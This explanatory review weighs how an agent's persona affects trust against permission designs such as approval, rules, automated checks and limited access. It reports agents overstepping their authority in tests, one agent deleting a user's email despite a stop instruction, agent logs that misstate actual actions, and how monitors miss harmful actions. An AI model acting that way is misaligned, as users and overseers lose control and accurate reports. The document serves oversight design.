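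In tests of four models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, at two levels of reasoning effort and in three kinds of agent software, the agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of 6,864 runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% to 26.6% depending on the combination. More reasoning made almost no difference overall. In matched pairs of tasks, agents overstepped more often under ordinary pressures (23.5%) than when someone had planted malicious instructions (17.6%), so keeping attackers out wouldn't solve the problem.

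Zhang and colleagues found that agents overstepped in 19.2% of tasks, but the rate in everyday use is probably a good deal lower, because the researchers built the tasks from known cases of overstepping and included the pressures that lead to it. Their statement that a user who delegates five tasks can expect an agent to overstep in one of them therefore goes too far. It would be a mistake to replace the 2% in the worked example with 19.2%, both for this reason and because many of these actions do little damage. More than a third of the overstepping happened in tasks where it caused no direct harm to safety or privacy. However, the researchers counted only the actions they had listed for each task, so they may have missed others.

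Across the 24 combinations of model, effort and software, there was no correlation between finishing tasks and staying within bounds. Three of the four models completed about 95% of the tasks, and one of them, GLM 5.3, also had the highest rates of completing a task while overstepping, at up to 24.8%. A user who judges an agent by whether it finishes the job therefore can't tell whether it overstepped. The user with the compilation error gets a working fix and may never see the forum post. Biswas and colleagues' participants learned slowly even though they saw every mistake, and users can't learn from mistakes they don't see.

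Agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for agents that did not. The difference remained after adjusting for the model, software, effort and subject area. This correlation does not establish that asking prevents overstepping, because agents may ask more readily in tasks where the limit is easy to notice. The simulated user was also unusually reliable. It answered whenever an agent asked and refused every proposal that went beyond its instructions, whereas people using Claude Code approve 97% of requests for single actions.

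### An inbox in February 2026

People who know the risks can misjudge them too. Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, connected OpenClaw to her email on 23 February 2026, according to SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026). She told it to suggest what to archive or delete, but to do nothing until she said so. The same set-up had worked for weeks on a test inbox. Her real inbox was much larger, and the agent seems to have lost the instruction to wait when it condensed the messages to fit its working memory.

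The agent started deleting email. Yue told it to stop, but it carried on. She couldn't halt it from her phone, so she ran to the computer it was working on. She later called the incident a "rookie mistake".

The agent's access allowed it to delete messages, and only her instruction in the conversation limited it. Salerno and colleagues argue that permission systems should separate what an agent may do from what the user asked for. This case shows why, since losing the instruction would have done no harm if the agent had only been able to read the inbox.

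Nothing in the account suggests that Yue gave the agent access because of its persona. Weeks of good behaviour are a much better explanation, and a respectable reason for trusting it. But that evidence came from an easier task, a small inbox, and the size of the inbox turned out to matter. Yue carried her belief in the agent over to a large inbox, much as Biswas and colleagues' participants carried theirs from grammar to travel planning.

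The persona could have mattered more afterwards. When Yue asked whether the agent remembered her instruction, it replied, "Yes, I remember, and I violated it". That sounds like a person admitting a fault, and it suggests that the agent remembered the rule and chose to break it. If the instruction had dropped out of the agent's working memory, the reply was a poor description of what had happened. A user who believed it might decide that the agent needed a firmer reprimand, and leave it with permission to delete.

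## Does changing how an agent presents itself correct misplaced trust?

The agent that deleted Summer Yue's email confessed to it, but she would probably have learned more about what to fix if it had reported that the instruction to wait was no longer in its working memory. *Why do we Trust Chatbots?* (2026) argues that people trust chatbots partly because of their conversational form, which can hide errors and uncertainty, and not only because of demonstrated competence. Changing that form might therefore correct some misplaced trust.

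A correction has to do more than lower trust, though. It should lead people to accept fewer wrong answers without rejecting as many right ones. Suppose an agent answers questions that have two possible answers, and the user picks the other answer whenever they reject the agent's. If the agent is right with probability a, and the user accepts a share r of its right answers and a share w of its wrong ones, the user is right with probability

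a × r + (1 − a) × (1 − w)

The table applies this to a user who starts by accepting 90% of the right answers and 70% of the wrong ones (invented figures).

| What the user accepts | User's score if the agent is right 50% of the time | User's score if the agent is right 95% of the time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 90% of right answers, 70% of wrong ones | 60% | 87% |
| 10 points fewer of both | 60% | 78% |
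| 10 points fewer of the wrong answers only | 65% | 87.5% |

General suspicion doesn't lower performance when the agent is right half the time. Researchers often use such an agent because it gives them equal numbers of right and wrong answers to compare. With an agent that is right 95% of the time, the same suspicion lowers performance by 9 points. So a design that only makes people warier can seem harmless in an experiment but hurt performance in actual use.

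This assumes all mistakes cost the same. In the earlier example with $500 failures, even refusing indiscriminately would have saved the user money. But the same wariness would also make that user refuse a better agent.

### Removing names, faces and "I"

If a name or a face leads people to judge an agent by what they know about humans, removing it should stop them from assuming human competence. In *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, Inie and Druga (2024) tested how the wording of product descriptions affected trust among 954 people. Some read descriptions of fictitious AI systems in humanlike terms, and others read versions without those terms. Overall, people were no more likely to trust the systems described in humanlike terms. The type of product, combined with the type of humanlike wording, seemed to matter more.

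Those participants only read about the products, but humanlike cues did not raise overall trust in working chatbots either, in the six-country experiment or in *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception*. Since the cues barely changed trust in these studies, removing them would have done little to correct misplaced trust.

These studies all compared separate groups of people, so none shows what happens when a developer removes the persona from an agent that somebody has used for months. By then the user can judge the agent by its past work, so the change in manner probably matters less.

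### Stating that the agent is a machine

Reminding people that an agent is a machine should prompt them to draw on what they know about machines instead of what they know about people. But a bare label gives most users no new information, because they already know the agent is software. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (Rahman, Cowan and Desai, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which radiologists rated identical advice lower when it carried an AI label. The label did not change their accuracy or how much they relied on the advice.

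Explaining how a system works helps people judge its answers, and the best test of this is the machine video by Chen and colleagues. Across all groups, people accepted 85% of the consistent answers from the fictitious model Theta and 62% of its self-contradictory ones. Those who had watched the machine video accepted 87% and 57%. The video made people more selective without making them more suspicious in general. In the first experiment, its viewers felt more positive about language models than people who saw no video (4.98 against 4.48 out of 7).

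This extra selectivity couldn't be expected to make people more accurate, because the researchers had made half of the self-contradictory answers correct and half of the consistent ones wrong. People accepted 80% of Theta's wrong answers and 71% of its right ones, perhaps because they already held mistaken beliefs about the subjects. In ordinary use, a contradiction often does point to a mistake, so a user who notices that an agent has reported an invoice as both sent and unsent has good reason to check.

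For personal data, a reminder could even backfire, because people share some things more readily with a machine than with a person.

### Expressing uncertainty

Unlike an agent's name, an expression of uncertainty can help people judge whether a particular answer is right. Most later work builds on an experiment that Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) reported in *I'm Not Sure, But*. They asked 404 people medical questions, with or without answers from a fictitious search engine based on a language model. Some answers expressed doubt in the first person ("I'm not sure, but...") and others impersonally ("It's not clear, but...").

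When the system expressed doubt in the first person, people became less confident in it and less likely to agree with it, and their own answers became more accurate. An exploratory analysis suggested that they improved because they accepted fewer of the system's wrong answers, though they still accepted some. This is better evidence of a correction than there is for removing a name or adding a label, but the correction was only partial. According to *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026), people with AI answers still did worse overall than those without, even though they could also consult other sources.

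Impersonal doubt had similar but weaker effects, which were not statistically significant. That doesn't establish that first-person wording works better, because the difference between a significant result and a non-significant one can be small. If it does work better, dropping "I" to make agents sound less like people may also make their doubt easier to ignore. Microsoft's design guidance, *Linguistic uncertainty expressions*, recommends first-person hedges based on this study. It also warns that measures against overreliance can backfire, and tells developers to test them with their own users.

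Later work supports the warning. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared ways of attaching uncertainty to an answer:

- Marks on individual tokens (words or parts of words) made people agree with the AI more often, without making them better at detecting its errors.
- Marks on the relations stated in an answer made people click fewer links and search the web less. They didn't agree more often, but they said they relied on the AI more, including on its uncertainty information.
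- Uncertainty about the answer as a whole made people less confident in their own final answers, as did the marks on relations.

Marking individual doubtful words may reassure people because it suggests careful checking. Someone who sees one word underlined might assume that the rest of the sentence is correct.

Hedges also have to appear where the model is uncertain. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) reviews evidence that language models rarely hedge because they tend to favour answers that sound helpful and decisive. In a 2023 study it cites, models' stated confidence averaged 94% across tasks, regardless of the quality of their explanations. Fine-tuning has since made hedges match models' uncertainty more closely, so developers can reduce this fault.

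Hedges can be much less precise if users respond by checking the answer rather than rejecting it. In the two-answer example, rejecting hedged answers helps only if more than half of them are wrong. Suppose an agent expresses doubt about ten payments, two of which are wrong. Refusing all ten would block eight good payments, but checking them could catch both mistakes in a few minutes.

### Adding explanations

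An explanation gives people reasoning to check, which should help them, but it can also make an answer look more competent to people who don't check it. Longer explanations, for example, raised people's confidence without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. Rahman and colleagues review research with a similar finding, that explanations can increase reliance on both correct and incorrect answers.

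Explanations may also lead people to delegate more. In *Please Take Over*, estate agents were more inclined to delegate apartment valuations to an AI when its workings were explainable. That may have been reasonable if they learned from the explanations that the AI valued apartments well, but the increase alone doesn't show that they delegated the right valuations.

Many agents will both have a persona and explain themselves. Li, Deng and colleagues (2026) studied this combination in *Trust Formation in AI Delegation*, using agents that act for their users and have static avatars and text explanations. In an online experiment with 900 people, adding humanlike cues to an agent that explained itself lowered trust. But in a preregistered eye-tracking experiment with 57 people in a laboratory, participants trusted the combination most.

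Li and colleagues link the reversal to how much people engaged with the task and attended to the social cues. On their account, a persona interferes with an explanation when people are only half attending but supports it when they concentrate. That is plausible, but the two experiments also differed in setting and participants. The laboratory sample was also small. If each person saw only one of the four designs, about 14 people saw each, and chance could account for some of the reversal.

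The online result deserves more weight because of its size, and probably also because of its setting, since someone approving a refund on a crowded train is more like an online participant than a person in an eye-tracking laboratory. Deng, Li and Zhang (2024) registered what appears to be the same project in *Delegation of Purchasing Tasks*. They planned to have people play a trust game with an agent and to record both their behavior and what they said about trusting it, which makes the work more relevant to delegation than a questionnaire alone would be. But both results concern how much people trusted the agent, so neither shows whether they trusted it more appropriately.

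### Making the manner less warm

Yazan and colleagues give the most useful evidence on warmth, because they varied the chatbot's manner and its correctness separately. They asked 199 people six difficult factual questions, such as which non-primate animals were the first to recognise themselves in a mirror. The chatbot gave each person three right answers and three wrong ones. The warm version reworded the neutral answers with emojis and emotional words, opened with "Amazing question!" and closed with an offer to explore the subject together. People could search the web or use other AI tools, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

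The table shows the estimated effect of warmth on the odds of each outcome, calculated from the published coefficients. The odds are the chance that an outcome happens divided by the chance that it doesn't.

| Outcome | Odds with the warm chatbot, relative to the neutral one | p-value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agreeing with the chatbot when it was right | 1.9 times | 0.057 |
| Agreeing with the chatbot when it was wrong | 2.1 times | 0.030 |
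| Answering correctly, over all questions | 1.2 times | 0.225 |

Warmth probably made people agree more with the chatbot whether it was right or wrong. The estimated effects are almost identical, although Yazan and colleagues emphasise the increase when the chatbot was wrong, since only that result passed the usual 5% threshold. If so, a cooler manner would reduce agreement with right and wrong answers alike. With a chatbot that was right half the time, that should leave accuracy about the same, and the experiment found no reliable change in accuracy.

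The experiment may understate the effect. People rated the neutral chatbot 4.78 out of 7 for warmth, compared with 5.66 for the warm one, so a cold chatbot might have made more difference. The researchers also dropped people who agreed with the chatbot on every question and finished in under five minutes, which would remove careless participants but could also have removed people who trust a chatbot blindly.

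The chatbot's warmth had no detectable effect on whether people checked other sources. Checking depended mostly on the person; 82 people visited websites other than AI tools for all six questions, and 63 did so for none. People who knew more about chatbots were more accurate when the chatbot was wrong and not reliably less accurate when it was right. A good correction should produce this pattern, but the finding is a correlation and involves what users know, not how the chatbot talks.

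A less warm manner might still help by making the agent more accurate, since training models to be warm made them less accurate. But people might not trust the agent more as a result, since Naveed and Fain's participants trusted the most accurate version less than the baseline.

### Personality and personal information

Warmth is only one part of an agent's manner. *The Bots of Persuasion* tested eight chatbots, each with a different combination of attitude (optimistic or pessimistic), style (authoritative or submissive) and reasoning (emotional or rational). The pessimistic chatbots tended to attract larger charity donations than the optimistic ones, which the researchers had not expected. They did so even though they left people in a lower mood and seemed less trustworthy. The experiment found no direct effect of a chatbot's overall personality on donations, but with 360 participants, about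 45 per chatbot, it could have missed a small one.

Rahman and colleagues separated an AI's style from its use of personal information. They had 240 people rank three pharmaceutical stocks with similar prospects, discuss them with an AI that argued for a ranking chosen in advance, and then rank them again. Depending on the group, the AI matched its style to each person's personality, framed its arguments around their circumstances and values, did both, or did neither. The AI used the same evidence and the same method of choosing which ranking to recommend in every group.

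The personal arguments raised the share of people who reconsidered their ranking from 35.0% to 59.2% and roughly doubled the odds of a larger move towards the AI's recommendation. Matching the style had no reliable effect on either. Neither the personal arguments nor the style matching detectably affected how correct, trustworthy or intelligent people thought the AI was. The stocks had no correct ranking, so participants didn't necessarily decide badly, but a survey of their trust would not have shown the AI's influence.

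People who began further from the AI's ranking moved more towards it, even though they judged its advice less correct. Some of this difference is unavoidable, because a person who already agrees with a recommendation cannot move closer to it.

The contrast between style and information matters for permissions because an agent's access to information could itself make people more likely to follow its advice, even if its persona stays the same. The experiment suggests this, though it used a personal profile rather than account data. Since June 2026, ChatGPT users have been able to connect their financial accounts and save details about their finances for later advice, so a permission they have already given might lead them to rely on its advice more.

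### The case for keeping a persona

If removing a persona barely changes what people do, users would lose something they enjoy and gain little protection. In the experiments described earlier, people sent more messages to the most humanlike chatbot and mostly preferred a humanlike one for discussing mental health. Familiar conversational habits can also make an agent easier to use. *From Fixed to Flexible* (2026) found that people who configured a chatbot's personality trusted automation more after using the chatbot. It attributes the increase to both the chatbot's performance and the agreeable qualities people chose. Comparing ratings from before and after use can't separate these causes, so some of the increase could come from using any chatbot that worked.

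Critics can reply that engagement is not a benefit in itself. The more someone uses an agent, the more chances they have to give it access. An attachment that grows over months also wouldn't appear in a ten-minute experiment. *From Fixed to Flexible* itself accepts that anthropomorphism encourages misplaced trust as well as engagement. It recommends using strong social cues sparingly in sensitive settings and handing over to a human quickly when needed.

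The reply is persuasive for companion chatbots, where attachment is much of the purpose. For agents that run errands, the evidence gives designers little reason to remove a name or a fuzzy face, and more reason to change how the agent words its reports. A dot could keep its character and its friendly, first-person voice and still tell the user exactly what to check by writing, "I found two people called Sam, and I'm not sure which one you mean."

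### From trust to permissions

Approving a single proposed action is much like accepting an answer, so the findings on uncertainty probably apply in part. If an agent says it is unsure which Sam to email before it sends the message, that should make some users stop and check. It is hard to predict how many, because half of the answers in several of these experiments were wrong. If an agent failed only once in a hundred actions, its user would see many more hedges on harmless actions than on harmful ones, unless the hedges matched the harmful actions very closely.

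Trust ratings are a poor substitute for recording what users allow an agent to do. Rahman and colleagues changed people's decisions without changing their ratings, and the gloomy charity chatbots lowered ratings without lowering donations. A company that tests a new persona only with a survey could miss a change in permissions or worry about one that hasn't happened.

Granting standing permissions is even less like what these experiments tested. Users grant them before seeing the work they will cover, so an agent's doubt about a particular action can't inform the choice. Under auto-approval, the agent may also have acted before anyone reads what it wrote. A manager could open the log and find "I'm not sure which Sam you mean" after the salary list has gone to a client. The doubt can prevent the mistake only if the software makes the agent stop and wait for an answer.

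## Which ways of asking for and limiting permission work best?

Software can stop an agent, or deny it the means to do damage, whatever the user thinks of it. In the earlier worked example, the expected harm from an action was the agent's failure rate, multiplied by the share of failures that no check catches and by the cost of a failure. The user's impression of the agent affects that harm only through the access they grant and how carefully they check. If a spending cap cut the cost of each failure from $500 to $50, the agent in that example would gain its user $3 per unattended action instead of losing them $6, even if the user still underestimated how often it fails.

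Suppose a user tells a dot "book my trip", meaning a flight and a hotel for a conference in July. The dot also tries to buy a $25 airport lounge pass that the user never mentioned.

| Design | What happens with "book my trip" | How a wrong impression of the agent can still do harm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Approval of every action | The user approves each search, form and payment, and sees a request for the lounge pass | The user approves without reading |
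| Approval of a plan | The user approves dates, a hotel and a budget before the work starts | A confident plan makes a poor choice look sensible |
| Checkpoints | The dot pauses after choosing a flight and again before paying | The user glances at the result and continues |
| Rules written in advance | "Ask before spending" covers the flight and the lounge pass alike | The user writes a generous rule or approves whatever the rule sends back |
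| Predicted permissions | The software shares a passport number because the user has shared it before | The software copies earlier decisions that the user based on the wrong impression |
| Automated check | A separate model compares the lounge pass with the request and may block it | The user trusts the agent and switches the check off |
| Limited access | The card works only for airlines and hotels, up to the budget | The user sets the limits too wide |

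### Approving every action or writing rules in advance

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* simulated a day that included the same lounge pass. Ting Yan, who ran the experiment, analysed data from 113 people from outside the software industry. Of the agent's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the day's tasks and seven were overreach, meaning that they went beyond what the user had asked for. Besides buying the pass, the agent tried to post publicly that the user was travelling and to read private messages.

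Yan compared approval of every action with two alternatives, automated review and rules set by the user. In automated review, a model let eight actions through and referred the other ten to the user. People in the rules group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and reading private information.

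| | Approval of every action | Automated review | Rules in advance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Overreach actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreach requests the user approved | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Average number of requests | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Average time spent on permissions | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

People who wrote rules blocked the least overreach, mostly because they set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask" and so still had to make those decisions during the day. They explicitly approved 133 of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead in this group.

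Only the difference between rules and approval of every action remained reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. Yan also added people to the rules group after random assignment had ended. This probably didn't cause the result, because the difference was slightly larger among the people assigned at random.

It isn't clear why people who had written rules approved more. The strictest of them chose "never", so they saw fewer requests, which raises the group's approval rate. But that can't explain why the group blocked less overall, since the 39.6% includes everything the "never" rules blocked.

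The categories were also too broad for a trip. A flight and a lounge pass both count as spending money, so "never" would block the flight and "allow" would let the agent buy the pass. For private information, however, "never" would have blocked two overreach actions and nothing useful. Still, 23 of 35 people chose "ask", which was reasonable because when they wrote the rule, they couldn't have known what "never" would block.

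Some of the approved overreach was probably welcome. Nearly everyone let the agent phone the airport to confirm the flight, and a real user who approves a $12 insurance policy has authorised it, even if the original request didn't include it. But even excluding the phone call, people approved 32% of overreach requests when they reviewed every action, 40% with automated review and 61% with rules. People in the rules group also approved 24 of the 56 requests for actions that they had said, before the simulation, the agent should never take.

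The model in the automated review had flagged all seven overreach actions, along with three necessary ones. If it had blocked them instead of asking, it would have stopped all the overreach, but also three useful actions. Instead, users approved almost half of the overreach it flagged. Yet people in all three groups reported similarly high levels of control, so a survey about feeling in control would not have shown the differences in protection.

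Rules can also fail in a real product because software must work out which rule covers which tool. When Yan tested a language model on this task, it failed to stop 14% of the tools that a "never" rule should have covered.

### Approving a plan and pausing along the way

A plan is easier for the user to judge than a series of clicks. For example, someone who can't tell whether a form submission is safe can still see that the hotel in the plan is an hour from the conference.

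An agent may not carry out the actions listed in its plan or log, though. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) watched eight people supervise commercial agents. The most frequent error was a mismatch between the action an agent listed and the one it carried out. In a travel task, the agent listed a click on 4 July, but the screen showed 9 July. A user who approved the right plan and then read only the log would have missed the error. Approving a plan protects the user much better if the software compares the booking with the approved dates and price before releasing the payment.

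Fluent writing is also more likely to mislead users in plan approval than in the other designs, because they are judging the agent's own prose. Long, confident wording could make a poor travel plan look sound, just as it made wrong answers look right. A standard form with the dates, total price and cancellation terms would give the agent less room to persuade the user.

Checkpoints let the user catch an error before the agent builds on it. Each one takes time, but without them the user may have to search the whole history for the first mistake, then wait while the agent redoes everything after it. An agent that has a 90% chance of getting each step right has only a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of getting ten right in a row. Zhou and colleagues' model estimates how long it takes to check for errors, find the first one and redo the work, then works backwards from the end of the task to find the fastest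 schedule of checks.

They tested the schedule with 48 people, who supervised simulated agents that filled shopping carts, edited images and played a cooking game. Tasks took an average of 229 seconds with checkpoints, 13.5% less than the 265 seconds with a single check at the end. Checkpoints cut the time by about 29% when the error came early but added 4.5% when it came late. Most participants (81%) preferred checkpoints.

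These savings would probably be smaller with today's agents. Every trial in the comparison contained an error, and the researchers had set the success rates so low (87.5% to 93% per step) that only about a third of runs would have finished without one. At 99.5% per step, an agent would complete ten steps without a mistake 95% of the time, and most checks would only slow the user down.

The study also measured time and preference, not harm. Payment is usually the last step of booking a trip, and a check there saves little time but can prevent the most expensive mistake. Zhou and colleagues suggest mandatory checkpoints for high-stakes actions, no matter how accurate the agent is. One pause before a non-refundable payment is probably more useful than several while the dot compares flights.

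### Predicting what the user would allow

Software could avoid most requests by predicting the user's answers. Wu and colleagues used choices from their study of data sharing to build a model that makes these predictions. It gives a language model the user's earlier decisions and personal details such as age and trust in AI, and adds recommendations based on people who made similar choices.

The model's predictions matched users' decisions 85.1% of the time. Users chose to share in about 69% of the decisions in the data, so a program that always predicted sharing would have scored the same. With no record of a user's earlier decisions, the model scored 66.9%, slightly worse than always predicting sharing. Decisions from only one to four earlier queries raised its score to 77.7%.

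The model was 94.4% accurate when it acted only on its most confident predictions, but these covered just 25.9% of requests, so users would still have to answer the rest. Without that restriction, it would have shared 15.2% of the data that users had said never to share. The researchers also tested it only on "always" and "never" decisions, leaving out every case in which people wanted the assistant to ask again. Those cases may be the hardest to predict.

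The model did poorly with some of the data a trip requires. It was right 75.9% of the time for travel itineraries and 59.1% for payment details. It was mostly too cautious with payment details, refusing 87.5% of the requests that users would have allowed. A dot using this model might find a good flight and then fail to pay for it, which is annoying but much safer than sharing payment details against the user's wishes.

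A bigger problem is that "accuracy" here means agreement with the user's choice, whether or not it was wise. Suppose a user lets a dot send their passport number to a restaurant website because they assume the site must need it. A perfect predictor would allow the dot to send it to the next restaurant too, and this would count as a success. One careless decision would become a standing permission, and the user would no longer see the requests that might have made them reconsider. If they approved the first request because they liked the agent's manner, that manner would still influence later permissions even after the agent's persona changed.

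Learning from ordinary use could make the problem worse. Participants in this study answered 20 questions with warnings, so their mistakes probably came more from misjudging what a task needed than from fatigue. But someone who clicks through 200 requests in an afternoon supplies 200 training examples, most of them made while paying the least attention. Salerno and colleagues warned about this danger.

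Yan suggests using the pattern of a user's approvals to propose a narrow rule for the user to confirm. For example, after the user approves several messages to the same hotel, the software could offer to allow messages to that hotel only. The user would then make one deliberate decision, instead of the software inferring a rule from many hurried approvals.

### Using a separate model as a check

An automated check can keep an agent's charm or confidence from affecting whether its actions are approved. Anthropic says that in Claude Code's version, a separate model receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but none of the agent's remarks. Anthropic removed the remarks so that they couldn't lead the model to a bad decision, and found that the check performed worse when it included both the remarks and the results of the agent's tools.

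The check has two stages. A quick filter examines riskier actions and errs towards blocking, then the model reasons more carefully about whatever the filter flags. In a test on 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff, the filter alone would have wrongly blocked 8.5%, and the full check wrongly blocked 0.4%. A blocked agent can look for a safer route. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

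When the check misses a dangerous action, it has usually detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. The instruction "Book my trip" would raise the same difficulty. It clearly covers a flight, perhaps a seat reservation and probably not a lounge pass, but the words don't specify where the permission ends.

Anthropic also compared the check with manual approval in real use. It examined Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to share data. A model graded how severe any harm was in each session and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a company's live database, appeared in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those with the check.

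These percentages cover only flagged sessions, so they don't show how often sessions caused harm overall. Suppose serious harm occurred in ten of every 10,000 sessions under both arrangements. If the safety system flagged 159 of every 10,000 manual sessions and 417 of every 10,000 automated ones, including all the harmful ones, the results would be 6.3% and 2.4% even though the check made no difference. The system could also have flagged manual sessions more often than automated ones, in which case the check would be better than it looks. Anthropic doesn't report how often the system flagged each kind of session.

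The check was also optional at the time, and the users who turned it on may have been more skilled or had safer work, which could make the check look better than it is. But the check lets agents work longer without interruption, which gives each session more chances to go wrong and could make the check look worse.

Anthropic was testing its own product, and it published the comparison in the announcement that made the check the default. It also chose the sessions, the scale and the grading model. The experiment with 1,053 paid testers also favoured the check, though, and didn't have the same selection problem. Both results concern coding, but in October the company announced that the check would become the default in most of its Claude apps, where people also do other kinds of work.

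The comparison probably shows that the check is safer than manual approval as people usually do it. It is weaker evidence about how the check compares with approval by someone who reads every request.

### Limiting what the agent can reach

An agent can't misuse access it doesn't have. To book the trip, a dot needs the calendar for July, one passport scan and a way to pay, not the whole calendar, the whole cloud drive or an unlimited card. *AC4A* (2026) describes a research system in which a user can type a request in ordinary language, such as to grant access to the calendar for July. The software turns the request into a precise permission, which the user can review before it takes effect.

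Such limits hold however much the user trusts the agent, unless the user widens them. They also work against both malicious instructions and mistakes. But they can't stop the agent from booking the wrong hotel within the budget, so they work best alongside a check on the actions they still allow.

Companies have been slow to offer this kind of control in their agents. For *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tried five agents from Anthropic and OpenAI in May and June 2026: Claude, Claude Cowork, Codex and two modes of ChatGPT. Users mostly had to choose between frequent requests and an automated reviewer they could barely see or control. In ordinary ChatGPT conversations, the researchers had to approve every action that a permission covered. ChatGPT's agent mode operated a browser on a remote computer. They found no permission settings for that browser, and the agent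 opened Gmail without asking. ChatGPT now has the four app settings described at the start, so part of this comparison is already out of date.

Claude offered a setting called "Needs approval", which sounds as if the user decides. But with that setting on, Claude created an email draft without asking, and a hidden label marked the action as requiring no approval. Users could prevent this only by removing the tool. Even a user who judged the agent perfectly could therefore be wrong about what they had permitted.

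Michael and Roesner also reviewed 21 permission systems proposed by researchers and found that none fully combined low effort for the user, formally defined rules, and enforcement that doesn't depend on an AI model's judgement.

### Rules for designers

Designers should have agents ask for permission rarely during long stretches of work. Anthropic's testers caught fewer dangerous commands as requests piled up. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates a reviewer who starts to tire after 25 requests. In the simulation, 57% of dangerous actions got through when the software asked about every action, compared with 42% when it asked about 64% of actions. This result follows from the assumption that reviewers tire at a steady rate, so it illustrates how extra requests could backfire but doesn't measure the effect in people.

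In Yan's experiment, people who reviewed every action blocked the most overreach, which seems to point the other way. But they saw only 18 requests in about 11 minutes, too few to tire them much. For one short trip, a dot could reasonably ask about every payment and message. An agent that takes hundreds of actions a day needs limits or an automated check for the routine ones, so that the user can focus on requests involving the passport or a payment.

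The requests that remain should show what will happen and whether the user can undo it. The best evidence for this comes from *Shall We Approve?* by Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one that built the prediction model. They point out that the same cleanup command can delete temporary files in one folder but the user's own work in another, depending on a file the command doesn't mention. Their system, Caper, runs each command in a sealed-off environment and records its effects, such as deleted files or attempts to read a password. A separate model then reads a short report of these effects. If that model rejects the command, Caper restores everything to its earlier state.

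Of 682 tasks designed to tempt agents into harm, 6.7% ended in harm with Caper, compared with 14.8% to 21.2% with six other systems. One of the six was Claude Code's automated check, though it ran on a different model from Anthropic's own. In another 102 tasks, a harmless-looking command hid code that destroyed a file. Caper allowed the harm in 7.8% of these tasks, while the other systems allowed it in at least 35.3%. Caper blocked only 1% of matching tasks in which the code was harmless. Showing the approving model a command's predicted effects also reduced harm, but only showing it the observed effects reduced false alarms as well.

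A model read those reports, so people might not benefit as much. Yan's participants saw plain descriptions that included the amount or recipient and still approved a good deal of overreach. Software also can't rehearse a trip by booking it and then undoing the booking, because some fares are non-refundable. Caper avoids this problem by cutting off outside connections. A useful request for permission to book the trip would give the total price and the deadline for free cancellation. For reversible actions, Yan suggests a short countdown during which the user can cancel. This would protect an attentive user without requiring another click.

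Permissions should also expire, though the evidence for this rule is indirect. Michael and Roesner found that the Claude Cowork app gave users no way to revoke its access to a folder. New sessions started without the access, but old ones kept it if the user returned to them. Only six of the 21 research proposals clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later. *AC4A* warns that withdrawing a permission may not end the access if an overlapping permission also allows it. An automatic end date would help people who forget what they have granted, but none of these studies tested whether it reduces harm.

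If permissions expire too often, renewals become another stream of requests to click through. Ending access when the task ends would be better. The dot could lose access to the passport scan once the airline issues the ticket, and to the calendar once the user gets home. Low-risk access, such as checking the weather, needn't expire.

People should base an agent's wider access on its measured record, not its manner. In the study of checkpoints, many participants considered filling a shopping cart simple and expected few checks, although agents often got it wrong. Zhou and colleagues propose starting from an agent's measured accuracy on each type of step and updating it after every success or failure. The record should also count unauthorised actions, because people can miss them when the task gets done. It should cover different types of task separately, such as flights and emails, because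 people tend to carry their confidence from one task to another.

A user's approvals should count towards an agent's track record only if the user was paying attention. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests planting known errors in an agent's work to see whether its supervisor notices them. If a user approves a planted request to book a hotel in the wrong city, their last 50 approvals are poor evidence that the agent deserves more freedom.

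No experiment has tested whether linking access to such a record reduces harm, and one person may not use an agent enough to build one. To be 95% confident that an agent fails less often than the worked example's break-even rate of 0.8%, a user would need to see about 373 similar actions in a row without a failure, which is far more trips than most people book in a lifetime. Companies could publish failure rates for each type of action across many users. Limiting access would also help. If limits capped the loss from each failure at $50, the break-even rate would rise to 8%, and about 36 successful actions in a row would be enough.
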